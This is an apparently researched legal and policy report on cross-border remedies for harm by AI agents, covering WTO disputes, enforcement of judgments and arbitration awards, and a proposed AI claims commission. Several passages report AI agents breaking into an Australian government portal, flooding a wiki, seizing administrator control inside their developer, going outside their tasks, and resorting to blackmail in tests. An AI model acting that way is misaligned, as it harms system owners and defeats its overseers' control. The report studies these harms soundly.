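Brazil got much more than Antigua by threatening the same kind of retaliation. It won a case over American cotton subsidies, and in 2009 arbitrators allowed it to retaliate, partly against American intellectual property. Before Brazil retaliated, the United States agreed to pay about $147 million a year into a fund for Brazilian cotton growers, and it paid another $300 million to end the dispute in 2014. Brazil was a large enough market that American companies pressed their government to settle.

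Suppose the United States refused licences to all foreign AI agents, including those of a small firm in Uruguay. Uruguay could bring a case and win. It could then block American cloud services, which would hurt the Uruguayan businesses that run on them, or stop protecting American software copyrights and risk losing investors. Neither measure would cost American companies enough to change American policy.

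#### Remedies that only look forward

Antigua's losses counted only from April 2006, when the deadline for compliance passed, so the United States owed nothing for the three years between the complaint and that date. A government could therefore ban a foreign agent service, lose the case, lift the ban just before its deadline and pay nothing. An AI company may release several generations of its product in three years.

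WTO panels have very rarely ordered remedies for past breaches. In 2000 one held that an Australian leather company should repay an illegal subsidy of A$30 million, but governments criticised the ruling and later panels did not follow it. Even if victims of an AI agent could bring a claim before a WTO panel, its usual remedy would not compensate them for harm that has already happened.

### The empty Appellate Body

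Every WTO member must agree to an appointment to the Appellate Body, and the United States has used this rule to block all appointments since 2017. According to *Developments Around the WTO Appellate Body*, by Japan's trade ministry (METI), only one Appellate Body member remained by December 2019, too few to hear an appeal, and that member's term ended a year later.

On 24 November 2026 Colombia, speaking for 132 members, proposed for the 102nd time that the committee begin filling the seats on the Appellate Body. The United States refused again. It argued that the Appellate Body had created rights and obligations that governments never agreed to, and it had earlier listed 56 examples from 2000 to 2019. These complaints predate Donald Trump's presidency. Barack Obama's administration blocked the reappointment of one judge in 2016, and Joe Biden's continued to block appointments. Some other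 governments also think that the judges sometimes overreached.

The committee cannot adopt a panel report while an appeal is pending, so a losing state can leave a ruling without legal effect by appealing to the Appellate Body while its seats are vacant. Lawyers call this appealing into the void. The trade lawyer Simon Lester compares it to the last years of the system before the WTO, when members could block panel reports. Saudi Arabia appealed into the void in the beoutQ case, which Qatar later dropped. The United States did so with the steel and aluminium rulings, and again in February 2026 with a ruling on its own tax credits, as Kanth (2026) reported in *In a twist, US appeals to Appellate Body that it keeps non-functional*.

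#### The interim arrangement

In 2020 a group of WTO members created a substitute, the Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement (MPIA). Its members agree to send appeals in disputes with one another to three arbitrators drawn from a pool of ten, and to accept the result. Cambodia's entry in September 2026 brought it to 62 members covering 60.4 per cent of world trade (The Brussels Times' *EU welcomes Cambodia to WTO arbitration scheme* (2026)). They include the EU and its member states, China, Japan, the United Kingdom, Brazil and Australia. The United States, India and South Korea have not joined.

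Under the arrangement, the outcome of a dispute over the Australian ban would depend on whose agents Australia had blocked. If they were Chinese, China could win a binding ruling, because both countries belong to the arrangement. If they were OpenAI's, the United States could win before a panel, but Australia could then block the ruling by appealing to the Appellate Body, which the United States has kept empty. The United States could do the same if it blocked an Australian agent and lost to Australia before a panel.

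The arrangement has produced few rulings so far. In July 2025, arbitrators ruled largely for the EU, which had complained on behalf of European technology companies about Chinese court orders that stopped patent owners from pursuing lawsuits in other countries. A similar case could arise if a court ordered a foreign claimant to drop a patent suit abroad against a local AI company, but not if the suit concerned a break-in by an AI agent.

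According to the European Commission, the EU's Enforcement Regulation also lets it respond when a country outside the arrangement blocks the settlement of a dispute by appealing to the WTO's Appellate Body, which can no longer hear cases. This power gives large economies a substitute for a final ruling, but it would be of little use to a country the size of Antigua.

#### Yaoundé and the reform talks

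In June 2022 WTO members set 2024 as the deadline for restoring a working dispute system, but they missed it. Their next chance came at the ministerial conference in Yaoundé, Cameroon, from 26 to 30 March 2026. The conference closed without a declaration or agreement on its main priorities (World Economic Forum, *MC14 in Yaoundé*, 2026). Members called dispute settlement reform a priority, and many supported resuming work "once the time is right" (eTrade for all, *Ministers exchange views on key WTO topics, consider paths forward at MC14*).

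Members' promise not to charge customs duties on electronic transmissions, which they had renewed since 1998, also lapsed at Yaoundé. A government could now try to charge duties on what a foreign agent delivers to users over the internet, unless another trade agreement prevents it.

In September, Trade β Blog's *WTO reform talks from 2022* (2026) found no reported progress on dispute settlement reform since December 2024. Members have started discussing it again, and at an information session on 27 October they considered making panel reports final. This would stop members from blocking rulings by appealing to the Appellate Body, which has no judges, and it would not require appointing new ones. The United States would then have to accept rulings that it can now ignore, so its agreement is doubtful.

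### What one member could disable

While the Appellate Body was functioning, compulsory jurisdiction constrained even the strongest members. Antigua could take the United States through a panel, an appeal and an arbitration without its consent. Australia has no similar way to bring a claim over the Medicare portal. Governments complied with most WTO rulings. In December 2003, President George W. Bush lifted tariffs on steel after the Appellate Body ruled against them and the EU prepared to retaliate against more than $2 billion of American exports.

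The WTO's founders made nearly every stage of a case automatic but left the appointment of judges open to a veto. They could have let judges stay on until they were replaced, or provided for a vote when members could not agree. Either rule would have made the paralysis harder to cause, though it might not have kept the United States in the system. A government that believes judges are inventing obligations, and has no practical way to overrule them, can still ignore rulings or leave.

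The MPIA suggests that other countries can carry on without a powerful member, but they lose jurisdiction over it. As *The WTO's Tale of Two Dispute Systems* puts it, "only those who join are bound". The MPIA's members still account for most of world trade. A voluntary body for harm by AI agents would have a larger gap in its coverage if the United States stayed out, because OpenAI and Anthropic, the companies whose agents caused the known incidents of 2026, are both American.

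## Collecting on a judgment, award or fine

Antigua won its gambling case at the WTO but has still not been paid. The same can happen to a private claimant. If the losing company does not pay, the winner has to find something the company owns, such as a bank balance or an invoice owed to it, and ask a court where that asset is located to seize it.

The winner can collect only from property that belongs to the company that lost. Suppose Helmut Leitner, the host of DseWiki, won a judgment in Austria against the American parent company. He could not take money from its Irish subsidiary, which is a separate company, but he could try to seize the parent's shares in it if the parent holds them directly.

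Under the Brussels I Regulation, the other EU member states must enforce the judgment without a separate recognition procedure, even though the defendant is American. The defendant's assets in Europe might be enough to cover a claim as small as Leitner's, but a claimant with a large judgment would probably have to collect in the United States.

### The Hague Judgments Convention

The Hague Conference on Private International Law's *Convention on the Recognition and Enforcement of Foreign Judgments* (2019) took effect in September 2023. It requires a court in one member state to enforce a qualifying judgment from another without re-examining the merits, as long as the treaty was in force between the two countries when the lawsuit began.

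According to HCCH's membership list, the convention binds the EU (except Denmark), the United Kingdom, Ukraine, Uruguay, Albania, Montenegro and Andorra. The United States signed in 2022 but has not ratified, and Australia has not signed. Leitner and Services Australia therefore cannot rely on the convention in California.

It would do little for them even if both countries joined. A judgment qualifies only if it has one of the listed connections to the country whose court gave it, such as the defendant being based there or having argued its case without contesting jurisdiction. For wrongs outside a contract, the claim must arise from death, physical injury, or damage to or loss of "tangible property", and the act or omission that directly caused the harm must have taken place in the country of the court.

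Suppose a London developer's agent deletes the customer database of a firm in Graz, and the firm wins its case in Austria. Data is not obviously tangible property, although the firm could argue, as some German courts have, that deletion damages the disk. It would still have to show that the harmful act happened in Austria, even though the developer's staff made their mistakes in London. According to the official commentary, the *Garcimartín-Saumier Report*, a judgment against a foreign manufacturer may fail this requirement even when its product physically injured somebody. A claimant might argue that a failure to warn happens where the product was used, but that argument suits a customer better than a stranger whose server an agent happened to find.

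The firm would do better to sue in London. The developer's assets are probably in England, so the firm would not need the convention to collect, although Austria would have to enforce an English judgment.

Garcimartín and Saumier explain that the narrow rule may prevent the arguments over "indirect" losses that have caused problems in other systems. But the rule is so narrow that it leaves out nearly all the harm AI agents have caused so far. The convention also excludes privacy claims and lets courts refuse to enforce punitive damages.

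Members may enforce more foreign judgments under their own law, but some enforce very few. Austria normally enforces a foreign judgment only if a treaty or regulation guarantees that the other country will enforce Austrian ones. An Ohio business that won at home against an Austrian developer would therefore probably have to sue again in Austria.

### Collecting a foreign judgment in California

No federal statute governs foreign judgments in general, but courts in all 50 states enforce them in some circumstances, according to The Legal 500. The Global Legal Post reports that 29 states, including California and New York, have adopted a model law from 2005, and that nine still use its 1962 predecessor.

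California's version covers final money judgments for any kind of harm, which makes it more favorable to an AI agent's victims than the Hague Convention. Under the California Legislature's *Code of Civil Procedure section 1715*, the winner must show that the judgment qualifies. The loser must then prove a ground for refusal from *Code of Civil Procedure section 1716*, such as fraud, late notice of the lawsuit, or a conflict with public policy. A judge cannot refuse merely because Austrian law differs from Californian law.

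Jurisdiction is the most likely obstacle. The judge will ask whether the foreign court had jurisdiction over the company under both that country's law and Californian standards. *Code of Civil Procedure section 1717* recognizes the foreign court's jurisdiction if, for example, the company voluntarily appeared there, had agreed beforehand to its jurisdiction, or had an office in the country and the claim arose from business done through that office.

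If OpenAI ignored the Austrian lawsuit, Leitner would meet none of these conditions. A bank account in Austria would probably not satisfy Californian standards, and OpenAI could argue that it aimed nothing at Austria because the agents chose the wiki themselves. The list in section 1717 is not exhaustive, so a judge could still decide that harm in Austria was enough.

If OpenAI stayed out of the Austrian case, it could still contest jurisdiction in California but would lose the chance to dispute the facts. If it defended the case on its merits, the judgment would be much easier to enforce in California. OpenAI could not contest jurisdiction at all if a Californian judge had earlier sent Leitner's lawsuit to Austria on condition that OpenAI accept the Austrian court's jurisdiction.

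Once a California court recognises a foreign judgment, the winner can enforce it like a local one. For example, the winner can take money from the debtor's bank accounts, question company officers under oath about the company's assets, and charge interest, generally at 10 per cent a year.

### Foreign fines in American courts

California's statute excludes "a fine or other penalty", so a government that fines an American developer cannot collect there. The best-known case began in 2000, when two French groups, the anti-racism league LICRA and a Jewish students' union, sued Yahoo in Paris over Nazi memorabilia on its auction site. The French court ordered Yahoo to block access to the material in France and threatened a penalty of 100,000 francs for each day of delay. Yahoo then asked a federal court in California to declare the orders unenforceable.

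In 2006, eleven judges of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, ended the case by dismissing Yahoo's suit in *Yahoo! Inc. v. La Ligue Contre Le Racisme*. They did not decide whether the French orders violated American free speech rights. Three judges thought the dispute premature, and three others thought the court had no power over the French groups. The lead opinion still called it "exceedingly unlikely" that any American court would make Yahoo pay the penalty.

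American judges decide whether a judgment is a penalty by asking whether its purpose is to punish an offence against the public or to compensate someone who suffered harm. Suppose an Australian court ordered OpenAI to pay A$2 million for repairs to the Medicare portal and another A$2 million as a civil penalty. A California court could enforce the first sum but not the second, because the statute excludes a judgment only "to the extent" that it is a penalty. Australia should therefore ask its judge to state the two amounts separately.

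### How regulators get paid

Foreign companies pay regulators' fines mainly because they want to keep their customers. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose AI models up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer with a turnover of €40 billion could therefore owe up to €1.2 billion. The Commission can also fine a company for refusing to take corrective measures, according to The Next Web.

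National authorities in the EU can enforce the Commission's fines against assets there. The Commission can also require a provider to restrict or withdraw a model from the EU market. A developer that earns billions from European subscribers would almost certainly pay a fine, though perhaps only after years of appeals.

Regulators have a much harder time collecting fines from a company that can do without their market. Between 2022 and 2024, authorities in Italy, Greece, France and the Netherlands fined Clearview AI, an American facial recognition company, about €90 million in total for breaking data protection law. Clearview said it had no place of business in the EU, and no payment has become public. A small country acting alone has the same problem, because a developer might leave its market rather than pay a large fine.

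The United States has also threatened countries that fine its technology companies. In February 2025 President Trump signed a memorandum directing officials to consider tariffs in response to foreign digital taxes, fines and rules that they judged unfair to American firms. When the European Commission fined Google €2.95 billion that September over its advertising business, Trump threatened a trade investigation. In December 2025 the US trade representative named European companies that might face restrictions in retaliation, including Spotify and the AI developer Mistral.

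The Commission did not withdraw the Google fine in response. But any government that wants to fine OpenAI now has to consider what its exporters could lose. A private victim's claim for damages is less exposed to this pressure, because it is harder to portray as an attack by a foreign government. Leitner could also receive money from such a claim, but not from a fine, since fines go to public budgets.

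### Arbitration awards

What makes awards easier to collect abroad than judgments is the New York Convention of 1958, which binds more than 170 countries, including the United States, Austria and Australia. If an American developer agreed to arbitrate with Leitner and lost, a federal court would have to enforce the award unless the company proved one of these defects:

- The arbitration agreement was invalid.
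- The company had no proper notice or no chance to present its case.
- The arbitrators decided something the parties had not submitted to them.
- The parties' agreed procedure, or the way they had agreed to choose the arbitrators, was not followed.
- The award is not yet binding, or a court where the arbitration took place has set it aside.

The court may also refuse if its own law does not allow arbitration of that kind of dispute, or if enforcement would violate public policy. It cannot refuse just because the arbitrators got the facts or the law wrong.

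The United States applies the convention only to disputes it regards as commercial, and a volunteer's complaint about a flooded wiki might not qualify. The Hague Rules on Business and Human Rights Arbitration address this by having both sides agree that their dispute counts as commercial.

Courts have even less room to refuse enforcement of an ICSID award. Howard Kennedy's *The UK Supreme Court clarifies state immunity in ICSID award enforcement* explains that each member of the ICSID Convention must enforce the money part of an award as if it were a final judgment of its own courts. The convention has no exception for public policy. Leitner could never hold such an award, but a government that won a counterclaim against a developer could.

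ICSID's rule has limited force when a state owes the money, because the convention leaves in place each country's law on state immunity, which protects embassies, military equipment and much other public property from seizure. In March 2026 the UK Supreme Court held that Spain and Zimbabwe could not use immunity to stop English courts from registering awards against them. Hill Dickinson's *Supreme Court dismisses state immunity defence to registration of ICSID arbitration awards* (2026) points out that English courts treat the power to hear a case against a state separately from the power to enforce against it. According to Ashurst, the ruling brought the United Kingdom into line with the United States and Australia.

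### Spain's unpaid awards

Spain promised generous payments to wind and solar power producers and then cut them. Foreign investors won a series of awards under the Energy Charter Treaty, an energy investment treaty. Staunton, the editor of European Business Magazine, says Spain owes 27 investors €2.29 billion, including more than €530 million in late-payment interest and legal costs. Spain argues that EU law prevents it from paying, and the European Commission has supported it by treating such payments as illegal state aid. Spain ranked as the least compliant state in a 2024 compliance study, according to Kluwer Arbitration Blog's *Spain Tops the Ranking as the Most Non-Compliant State* (2025).

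The investors have had more success outside the EU. Chambers' *Investor-State Arbitration 2025* (2025) reports that Australia's Federal Court ordered Spain to pay over €469 million on four awards. It also reports that a Swedish appeal court declared another award invalid because it conflicted with EU law.

Collection has been slow even in the United States. A court case over an award of about €22 million began in 2022 and did not produce an opinion until May 2026 (Transnational Dispute Management's *Baywa RE AG v Kingdom of Spain*, 2026). The US Supreme Court refused to hear Spain's appeal in a group of similar cases, but Spain planned to keep fighting (Law360's *Spain To Seek 2nd Chance In Award Enforcement Cases*). In August a judge in Washington let two investors begin seizing Spanish assets over an award worth more than $156 million. The judge also refused to block their subpoenas about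 what Spain owned (Mealey's *Investor Can Enforce Award Worth More Than $156M Against Spain, Judge Says*, 2026).

By October, four new rulings had brought the number of American judgments against Spain to 13 (El Español's *La Justicia de Estados Unidos suma cuatro nuevas condenas contra España* (2026)). Economía Digital's *España suma cuatro nuevas condenas en EEUU* (2026) put the enforceable debt at about €935 million.

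The creditors have had to search for property themselves. *Los acreedores de España por las renovables se preparan para cobrar* (Morcillo, 2026) reports that they had identified 400 Spanish assets by August. They seized the Instituto Cervantes, a Spanish cultural centre in the Dutch city of Utrecht, according to *Habla el ejecutor del embargo del Cervantes por los impagos de Sánchez* (Sánchez de la Cruz, 2026). Before the 2026 football World Cup, they also looked for American firms that owed money to Spanish sports bodies, Staunton reported. Spain has paid at least one award, the €32 million it owed the Japanese company JGC, in June 2025.

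An AI developer that won an award over a ban on its agents might have to wait as long if the government refused to pay. A victim would find it easier to collect from a developer, because a private company has no immunity and its main assets are usually easy to find.

### Orders to stop an agent or delete data

For a victim under attack, stopping the agent is more urgent than getting money. The victim can often act first, blocking the agent's addresses and cancelling stolen passwords within minutes. The company running the agent can end its sessions almost as quickly. The developer of a commercial model can close the account of a customer who uses it to run the agent, and a cloud company can shut down servers rented for the agent. If the agent runs on a downloaded model and the operator's own machines, only the operator or the local authorities can stop it.

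A court order matters when the people who could stop the agent refuse to. An Austrian order would be slow to take effect in California. The Hague Convention covers final orders to do or stop something but excludes interim ones, and California's statute covers only money judgments. A Californian judge would therefore rely on comity, the courtesy that courts extend to foreign rulings. In the Yahoo case, the Ninth Circuit found only one Californian ruling on a foreign injunction, a 1994 decision by the state's Supreme Court about a Mexican guardianship order. The Supreme Court accepted that it could enforce such orders but declined to enforce that one. An Austrian court could fine OpenAI for disobedience, but it could not collect the fine in America.

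Leitner would do better to ask a court in San Francisco. A federal judge can issue a temporary restraining order within a day or so if serious harm is imminent, and can punish anyone who disobeys it. An order issued without notice to the other side normally lasts up to 14 days, and the judge can extend it once for the same period before holding a hearing. That would have been fast enough for the wiki, where agents were active for weeks, but too late for the Medicare portal, where the intrusion was over long before Services Australia learned of it.

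Courts can also act when nobody knows who the operator is. In February 2010 Microsoft persuaded a federal judge in Virginia to order the shutdown of 277 internet domains that criminals were using to control Waledac, a network of infected computers. The order worked because the company that managed the domains was in Virginia. An agent's operator could avoid such an order by using services in countries whose courts would not cooperate.

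Courts need to word orders carefully. In the French case, two of the three experts thought Yahoo could identify almost 90 per cent of the users in France who looked for the banned auctions. An order to keep agents off Austrian websites would be harder to obey, because a web address often does not show where a server is. A clearer order would let test agents visit only sites on an approved list.

An order to delete copied data can destroy evidence, so the judge should first have a sealed copy made. Someone independent would also have to check that the company complied. If the company has trained a model on the data, deleting the files is not enough. In such cases the US Federal Trade Commission has made companies destroy the models too, as it did with the photo app Everalbum in 2021.

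California's lawsuit, which asks for court orders on how OpenAI tests and monitors its models, could protect foreign websites better than an order from a foreign court. One of its two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation, can appoint and remove the commercial company's board. *California sues OpenAI, says it lost control of AI agents* (Rijo, 2026) quotes the complaint as saying that the Foundation also oversees safety at the commercial company's affiliates. The complaint also alleges that agents took administrator-level control of systems inside OpenAI. If that is true, even a company willing to obey a court order might have trouble making its agents comply.

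### Routes to a US developer

The table applies these rules to a developer based in the United States. The times are rough estimates. For money, they run from the day the claimant has the final judgment, award or fine. For orders, they run from the day the claimant asks for one.

| Result | Legal route | Likely obstacle | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Californian damages judgment | Direct enforcement in California | Few, once appeals are over | Weeks to months |
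| Austrian damages judgment, collected in the EU | Brussels I Regulation | Finding assets that the American company itself owns | Weeks to months |
| Austrian or Australian damages judgment, collected in California | State law on foreign money judgments | Whether the foreign court had jurisdiction | Months, or over a year if the developer resists |
| Private arbitration award | New York Convention | Getting the developer to agree to arbitrate in the first place | Months |
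| ICSID award on a state's counterclaim | ICSID Convention | The developer must have sued the state first | Months |
| European Commission fine | Enforcement in the EU, backed by control of the market | Appeals and American trade threats | Months, or years if the developer appeals |
| Australian fine or civil penalty | Enforcement in Australia only | Few local assets, and no help from American courts | Months, or never |
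| Austrian order to stop an agent | Comity in California | Almost no precedent | Months, too late for most attacks |
| Californian order to stop an agent | Restraining order, backed by punishment for contempt | Proving that serious harm is imminent | Days |

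## Proposals for a dedicated mechanism

A lawsuit over a flooded wiki or a hacked statistics portal can easily cost more than the damage. A body created for AI disputes could decide such claims more cheaply and pay the winners from money that companies deposited in advance. The best-known proposals for AI treaties include no such body. They are meant to protect human rights or prevent catastrophes, and their clauses on disputes deal mainly with disagreements between governments.

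### What the AI treaty proposals offer victims

The Council of Europe's framework convention on AI, which opened for signature in September 2024, is the only one of these texts that governments have adopted. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* lists 21 signatories, including the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Japan and the EU, but not Australia. Only the EU has ratified it, as the Council of Europe (2026) announced in May. The convention takes effect after five ratifications, including at least three by Council of Europe members, and the EU is not a member.

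Article 14 of the *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* (Council of the European Union, 2024) requires each country to offer "accessible and effective remedies" for human rights violations that result from AI systems, including a way to complain to its authorities. This would help someone who lost a welfare payment because of a faulty algorithm, but it would do little for Services Australia, because a government agency has no human rights. Helmut Leitner, who hosts DseWiki, could argue that the agents interfered with its users' freedom of expression, but a judge might well see thousands of junk pages as ordinary damage rather than a human rights violation.

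The convention applies fully to public authorities and to companies acting for them, but each country declares whether it will apply the same rules to other companies or take other measures. Norway chose the convention's rules, Ukraine chose other measures, and the EU relies on its AI Act. Research on systems that are not yet available for use is exempt, unless the tests could interfere with human rights. Tests of an agent with access to the open web arguably could interfere with those rights, since the agent can reach other people's data.

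If Norway thought the United States was breaking the convention, the two countries would have to negotiate or agree on another peaceful way to settle the dispute. A conference of the members can help them reach a "friendly settlement" but cannot impose one. The duty to exchange information may be more useful. Members must, as appropriate, share information about significant risks, including those in research or private companies. If Australia and the United States both belonged, Australia could rely on this duty when asking what American officials knew about OpenAI's agents.

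Villalobos and Maas, in *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach*, criticise the convention's exceptions for companies and for work done before release. They propose a new worldwide framework convention, a treaty that sets out broad duties and leaves the details to later agreements called protocols. Where governments already agree, the treaty would contain specific rules from the start. It would also list the protocols that members must negotiate, perhaps with deadlines, and could make access to members' markets depend on meeting its standards.

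A protocol on compensation would fit this design, but Villalobos and Maas do not propose one, and earlier protocols have often been slow to take effect. The Kyoto Protocol took effect 11 years after the UN climate convention, and the Paris Agreement 22 years after it. The Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer, however, took effect about four months after its parent convention. The Basel Convention left liability for hazardous waste to a later protocol, which is still not in force.

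*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a Conditional AI Safety Treaty. Developers that trained a model with more than a set amount of computing power would have to undergo audits of the model, their security and their management. If a government's AI safety institute found the risk unacceptable, the government would have to ensure that development paused. The proposal has no procedure for disputes and does not address compensation. It does call for companies to report incidents, because the public may respond only to evidence of concrete harm. A body that handles claims would also need these reports.

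*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which accompanies Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is much stricter. Yudkowsky and Soares believe that superintelligent AI would kill everyone, and the treaty would ban the training of powerful models. A member that suspected another of a breach could demand an explanation within five days, though the draft is unclear on whether that period starts with the complaint or with the other member's acknowledgement of it. If the explanation did not settle the matter, a council of 15 governments would decide by majority. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council would have seats on it but no veto. The council could not award damages, but it could require more monitoring, make a country give up AI hardware, call for sanctions or recommend "Protective Actions", which can include sabotage and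 military strikes.

*Treaty-Following AI* proposes that developers build agents that follow instructions except where doing so would breach a particular treaty. If the treaty prohibited unauthorised access, such an agent should refuse to run commands on the Medicare server. But the article covers only agents that governments deploy, so it would not cover OpenAI's. It argues that a state should be responsible for what its own agents do, and it discusses tribunals that would interpret the treaties.

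The proposal depends on agents reliably obeying such limits, but the article itself cites tests in which models resorted to blackmail despite direct orders not to. Some of the Hugging Face agents also knowingly went outside their tasks.

Four of the five proposals contain no route for victims, and the Council of Europe convention offers only a narrow one through national authorities.

| Proposal | Status | Who can complain | Possible result | Route for victims |
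|---|---|---|---|---|
| Council of Europe convention | One of five ratifications | One member against another | Negotiated settlement | National remedies for human rights violations |
| Framework convention with protocols | Academic proposal | Not specified | Not specified | None |
| Conditional AI Safety Treaty | Academic proposal | Not specified | Governments pause risky models | None |
| Draft treaty against superintelligence | Illustrative draft | One member against another | Monitoring, loss of hardware, sanctions or force | None |
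| Treaty-following agents | Academic proposal | Depends on the treaty | A ruling on what the treaty means | None |

### Claims commissions that paid

Governments have set up claims commissions to decide large numbers of victims' claims arising from one event or conflict. The two best-known modern commissions paid billions of dollars to people and companies that could not have collected through ordinary courts.

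#### The Iran–US Claims Tribunal

When militants took hostages at the US embassy in Tehran in 1979, President Jimmy Carter froze about $12 billion of Iranian assets. American companies were already suing Iran over contracts and property lost in the revolution. The two governments had no diplomatic relations and negotiated through Algeria. Under the Algiers Accords of January 1981, Iran released the hostages, the United States released most of the assets, and the American lawsuits moved to a new tribunal in The Hague.

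Iran and the United States each appointed three of the nine judges, and those six chose the other three from third countries. Claimants had until January 1982 to file. People and companies with claims of $250,000 or more presented their own cases, and governments presented smaller claims.

The accords put $1 billion of the released money into a security account in the Netherlands to pay the tribunal's awards to Americans. Iran had to top up the account whenever it fell below $500 million. It stopped doing so in the early 1990s, and in 2000 the tribunal found that Iran had broken its promise. But by then the account had paid most of the winners.

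Iran had no such account to draw on when it won against an American company. In 1992 a US appeals court refused to enforce an award against the aircraft engine maker Avco because the tribunal had misled the company about what evidence it needed to submit.

The tribunal handled small claims badly. By 1990 it had decided few of the roughly 2,800 small American claims. That year Iran agreed to pay a lump sum of $105 million, and an American commission took over dividing it. The hostages fared worse, because the accords barred their claims against Iran.

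#### The UN Compensation Commission

After a US-led coalition drove Iraqi forces out of Kuwait in 1991, the UN Security Council declared Iraq liable for the direct losses its invasion had caused and created a commission in Geneva to assess them. Each government collected claims from its citizens and companies and filed them together. The commission received about 2.7 million claims.

The commission could not hold a hearing for each of 2.7 million claims. It gave priority to individuals and paid many of them fixed sums. People who had fled Iraq or Kuwait could each receive $2,500 with simple proof of departure, or $4,000 if they gave up other claims. Staff checked these claims against travel records by computer and used sampling for other large groups of claims. The commission examined claims from companies and governments more fully, and it finished its decisions in 2005.

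The Security Council at first reserved up to 30 per cent of Iraq's oil export revenue for the fund, then lowered the share in stages. Iraq made its last payment in January 2022.

| | Iran–US Claims Tribunal | UN Compensation Commission |
|---|---|---|
| Created | 1981 | 1991 |
| Claims | Almost 4,000 | About 2.7 million |
| Amount awarded | More than $2.5 billion to Americans | $52.4 billion of $352 billion claimed |
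| Source of money | Frozen Iranian assets | A share of Iraqi oil revenue |
| Time taken | About 20 years for private claims; some government claims still open after 40 | 14 years to decide, 31 to finish paying |

Iraq had little say in most of the UN Compensation Commission's decisions on Gulf War claims, and its lawyers complained about this for years. The commission could limit Iraq's role because the Security Council had already decided that Iraq was liable. An AI company would insist on a hearing, at least over whether its agent caused the damage, so only the valuation of small losses could be handled as automatically.

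Governments controlled Iranian and Iraqi money before anybody filed a claim with the Iran–United States Claims Tribunal or the United Nations Compensation Commission. Iran accepted the tribunal partly to recover the rest of its assets, and Iraq had little choice after losing the Gulf War. No government has frozen OpenAI's assets, and there is no good reason to do so. An AI claims commission would need companies to deposit money in advance in exchange for something they want, such as permission to sell their products.

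Governments can also start collecting claims before they have the money to pay them. The Council of Europe's *Register of Damage for Ukraine now fully open for compensation claims* (2026) announced that people could now report lost access to healthcare and education, and environmental damage, caused by Russia's invasion. The register records claims but does not decide or pay them. A similar register for AI incidents would be cheap and would preserve evidence from victims who cannot yet sue.

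### The choices a mechanism would have to make

#### Who may claim

Leitner needs to be able to file directly, since a government may not pursue a claim over a wiki. Direct access for everyone could bring in thousands of small claims, but fixed payments like the UN commission's could make them manageable. A website owner could receive a standard sum, say €2,000, on proof that an agent had flooded the site. DseWiki's public edit history would be enough proof. Anyone claiming more would have to prove the loss. Government agencies should be able to claim repair costs on the same terms as companies.

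#### How companies are bound

Governments have four main ways to bind companies to a tribunal, and they can combine them.

| Method | Advantage | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Treaty whose members require their own companies to take part | Covers companies with no customers abroad | Reaches OpenAI and Anthropic only if the United States joins |
| Licence to develop or run powerful models | Can cover internal tests | Works only where the company operates |
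| Condition of selling AI services in a country | Importing countries can act without the United States | A company may leave a small market |
| Voluntary pledge | Needs no legislation | Careless companies will not sign, and others can withdraw |

A condition on market access looks like the most practical option for countries that mostly buy AI. Under WTO rules, it would have to apply equally to local developers. It would also have to cover unreleased agents, such as those in the 2026 cases.

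#### What triggers a case

A company's own notice that its agent had entered or disrupted someone else's system should be enough to open a case. Victims should also be able to open one with their own evidence, because companies would have a reason to keep quiet if a case depended on their notice. Companies should pay a penalty for late notice. A time limit should run from the day the victim learns of the agent's involvement, since some victims find out months after the incident.

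The rules could cover both intrusions and misuse of an open site by applying whenever an agent does something the site's owner has forbidden or would obviously have refused. This test would exclude most ordinary web crawlers, though borderline cases would be disputed.

#### Who keeps the logs

The company behind an AI agent could keep the agent's logs but be required to submit a daily fingerprint of them. A fingerprint is a short code calculated from the logs, and it changes if anyone alters them. After an incident, the company would give the full logs to an independent custodian, and an expert could check them against the fingerprints. This would be better than relying on the company's copy alone, which the victim would have to trust, or keeping every company's logs in a public store, which would attract hackers.

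Fingerprints cannot show that a log was accurate when it was made, so companies would still have to record agents' actions on systems that the agents cannot access.

#### Who pays

The company that ran the agent should normally pay, from a deposit modelled on the Iranian security account. A shared fund, like the one for oil spills, could pay when nobody can trace the agent. The deposit should scale with the company's agent operations, so that start-ups can afford it.

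#### Interim orders

A commission could act faster than a foreign court if it had an officer on duty at all hours. The officer could order a company to keep its agents off a named system, preserve logs or warn other likely victims. The order should expire after a few days unless a panel confirmed it after hearing from the company. The decision to shut down a whole model should stay with governments, because hospitals and businesses may depend on it.

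The Iran–US tribunal also issued interim orders, including a 1983 request that Iran seek a pause in a parallel lawsuit in Tehran. It had no police to enforce them and relied on the two governments to comply. An AI commission could deduct a daily charge from the deposit of a company that ignored an order.

### An illustration: the Medicare case before a commission

This example is hypothetical, but the dates on which OpenAI recorded and reported the intrusion are real. Suppose Australia and a group of other countries had required every AI developer selling there to join a claims commission, and OpenAI had paid a $20 million deposit. The rules give a company five days to report an intrusion and add 1 per cent to any award for each day of delay.

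OpenAI's security team has a record of the intrusion by 12 August 2026, so its notice is due on 17 August. It reports on 10 September, 24 days late. The commission receives the notice and telephones a named Australian official within the hour, whereas the real notice waited in a public inbox.

On 11 September the duty officer orders OpenAI to preserve the records of the run and keep its test agents off Australian government systems. OpenAI gives the logs to the custodian two weeks later. An expert confirms that the logs match the fingerprint from 18 June and sends both sides a report on what the agent did, leaving out the details of how it broke in.

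Services Australia claims A$900,000 in mid-November. OpenAI admits the intrusion but disputes the amount and points out that the portal had a serious flaw. In late January 2027 a three-member panel decides the case on written submissions and one video hearing.

| Item | Claimed (A$) | Allowed (A$) | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary salaries | 300,000 | 0 | The agency would have paid them anyway |
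| Overtime and outside specialists | 350,000 | 350,000 | The intrusion caused this cost |
| New security measures | 250,000 | 150,000 | The rest were upgrades the portal already needed |
| **Subtotal** | **900,000** | **500,000** | |
| Reduction of 20 per cent | | −100,000 | The agency's own carelessness |
| Late notice, 24 per cent of 400,000 | | +96,000 | 24 days' delay |
| **Award** | | **496,000** | |

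The commission pays the award from the deposit in late February, about five and a half months after the notice, and OpenAI tops up the deposit. The charge for late notice looks like a penalty, but the deposit means nobody has to ask a Californian court to collect it.

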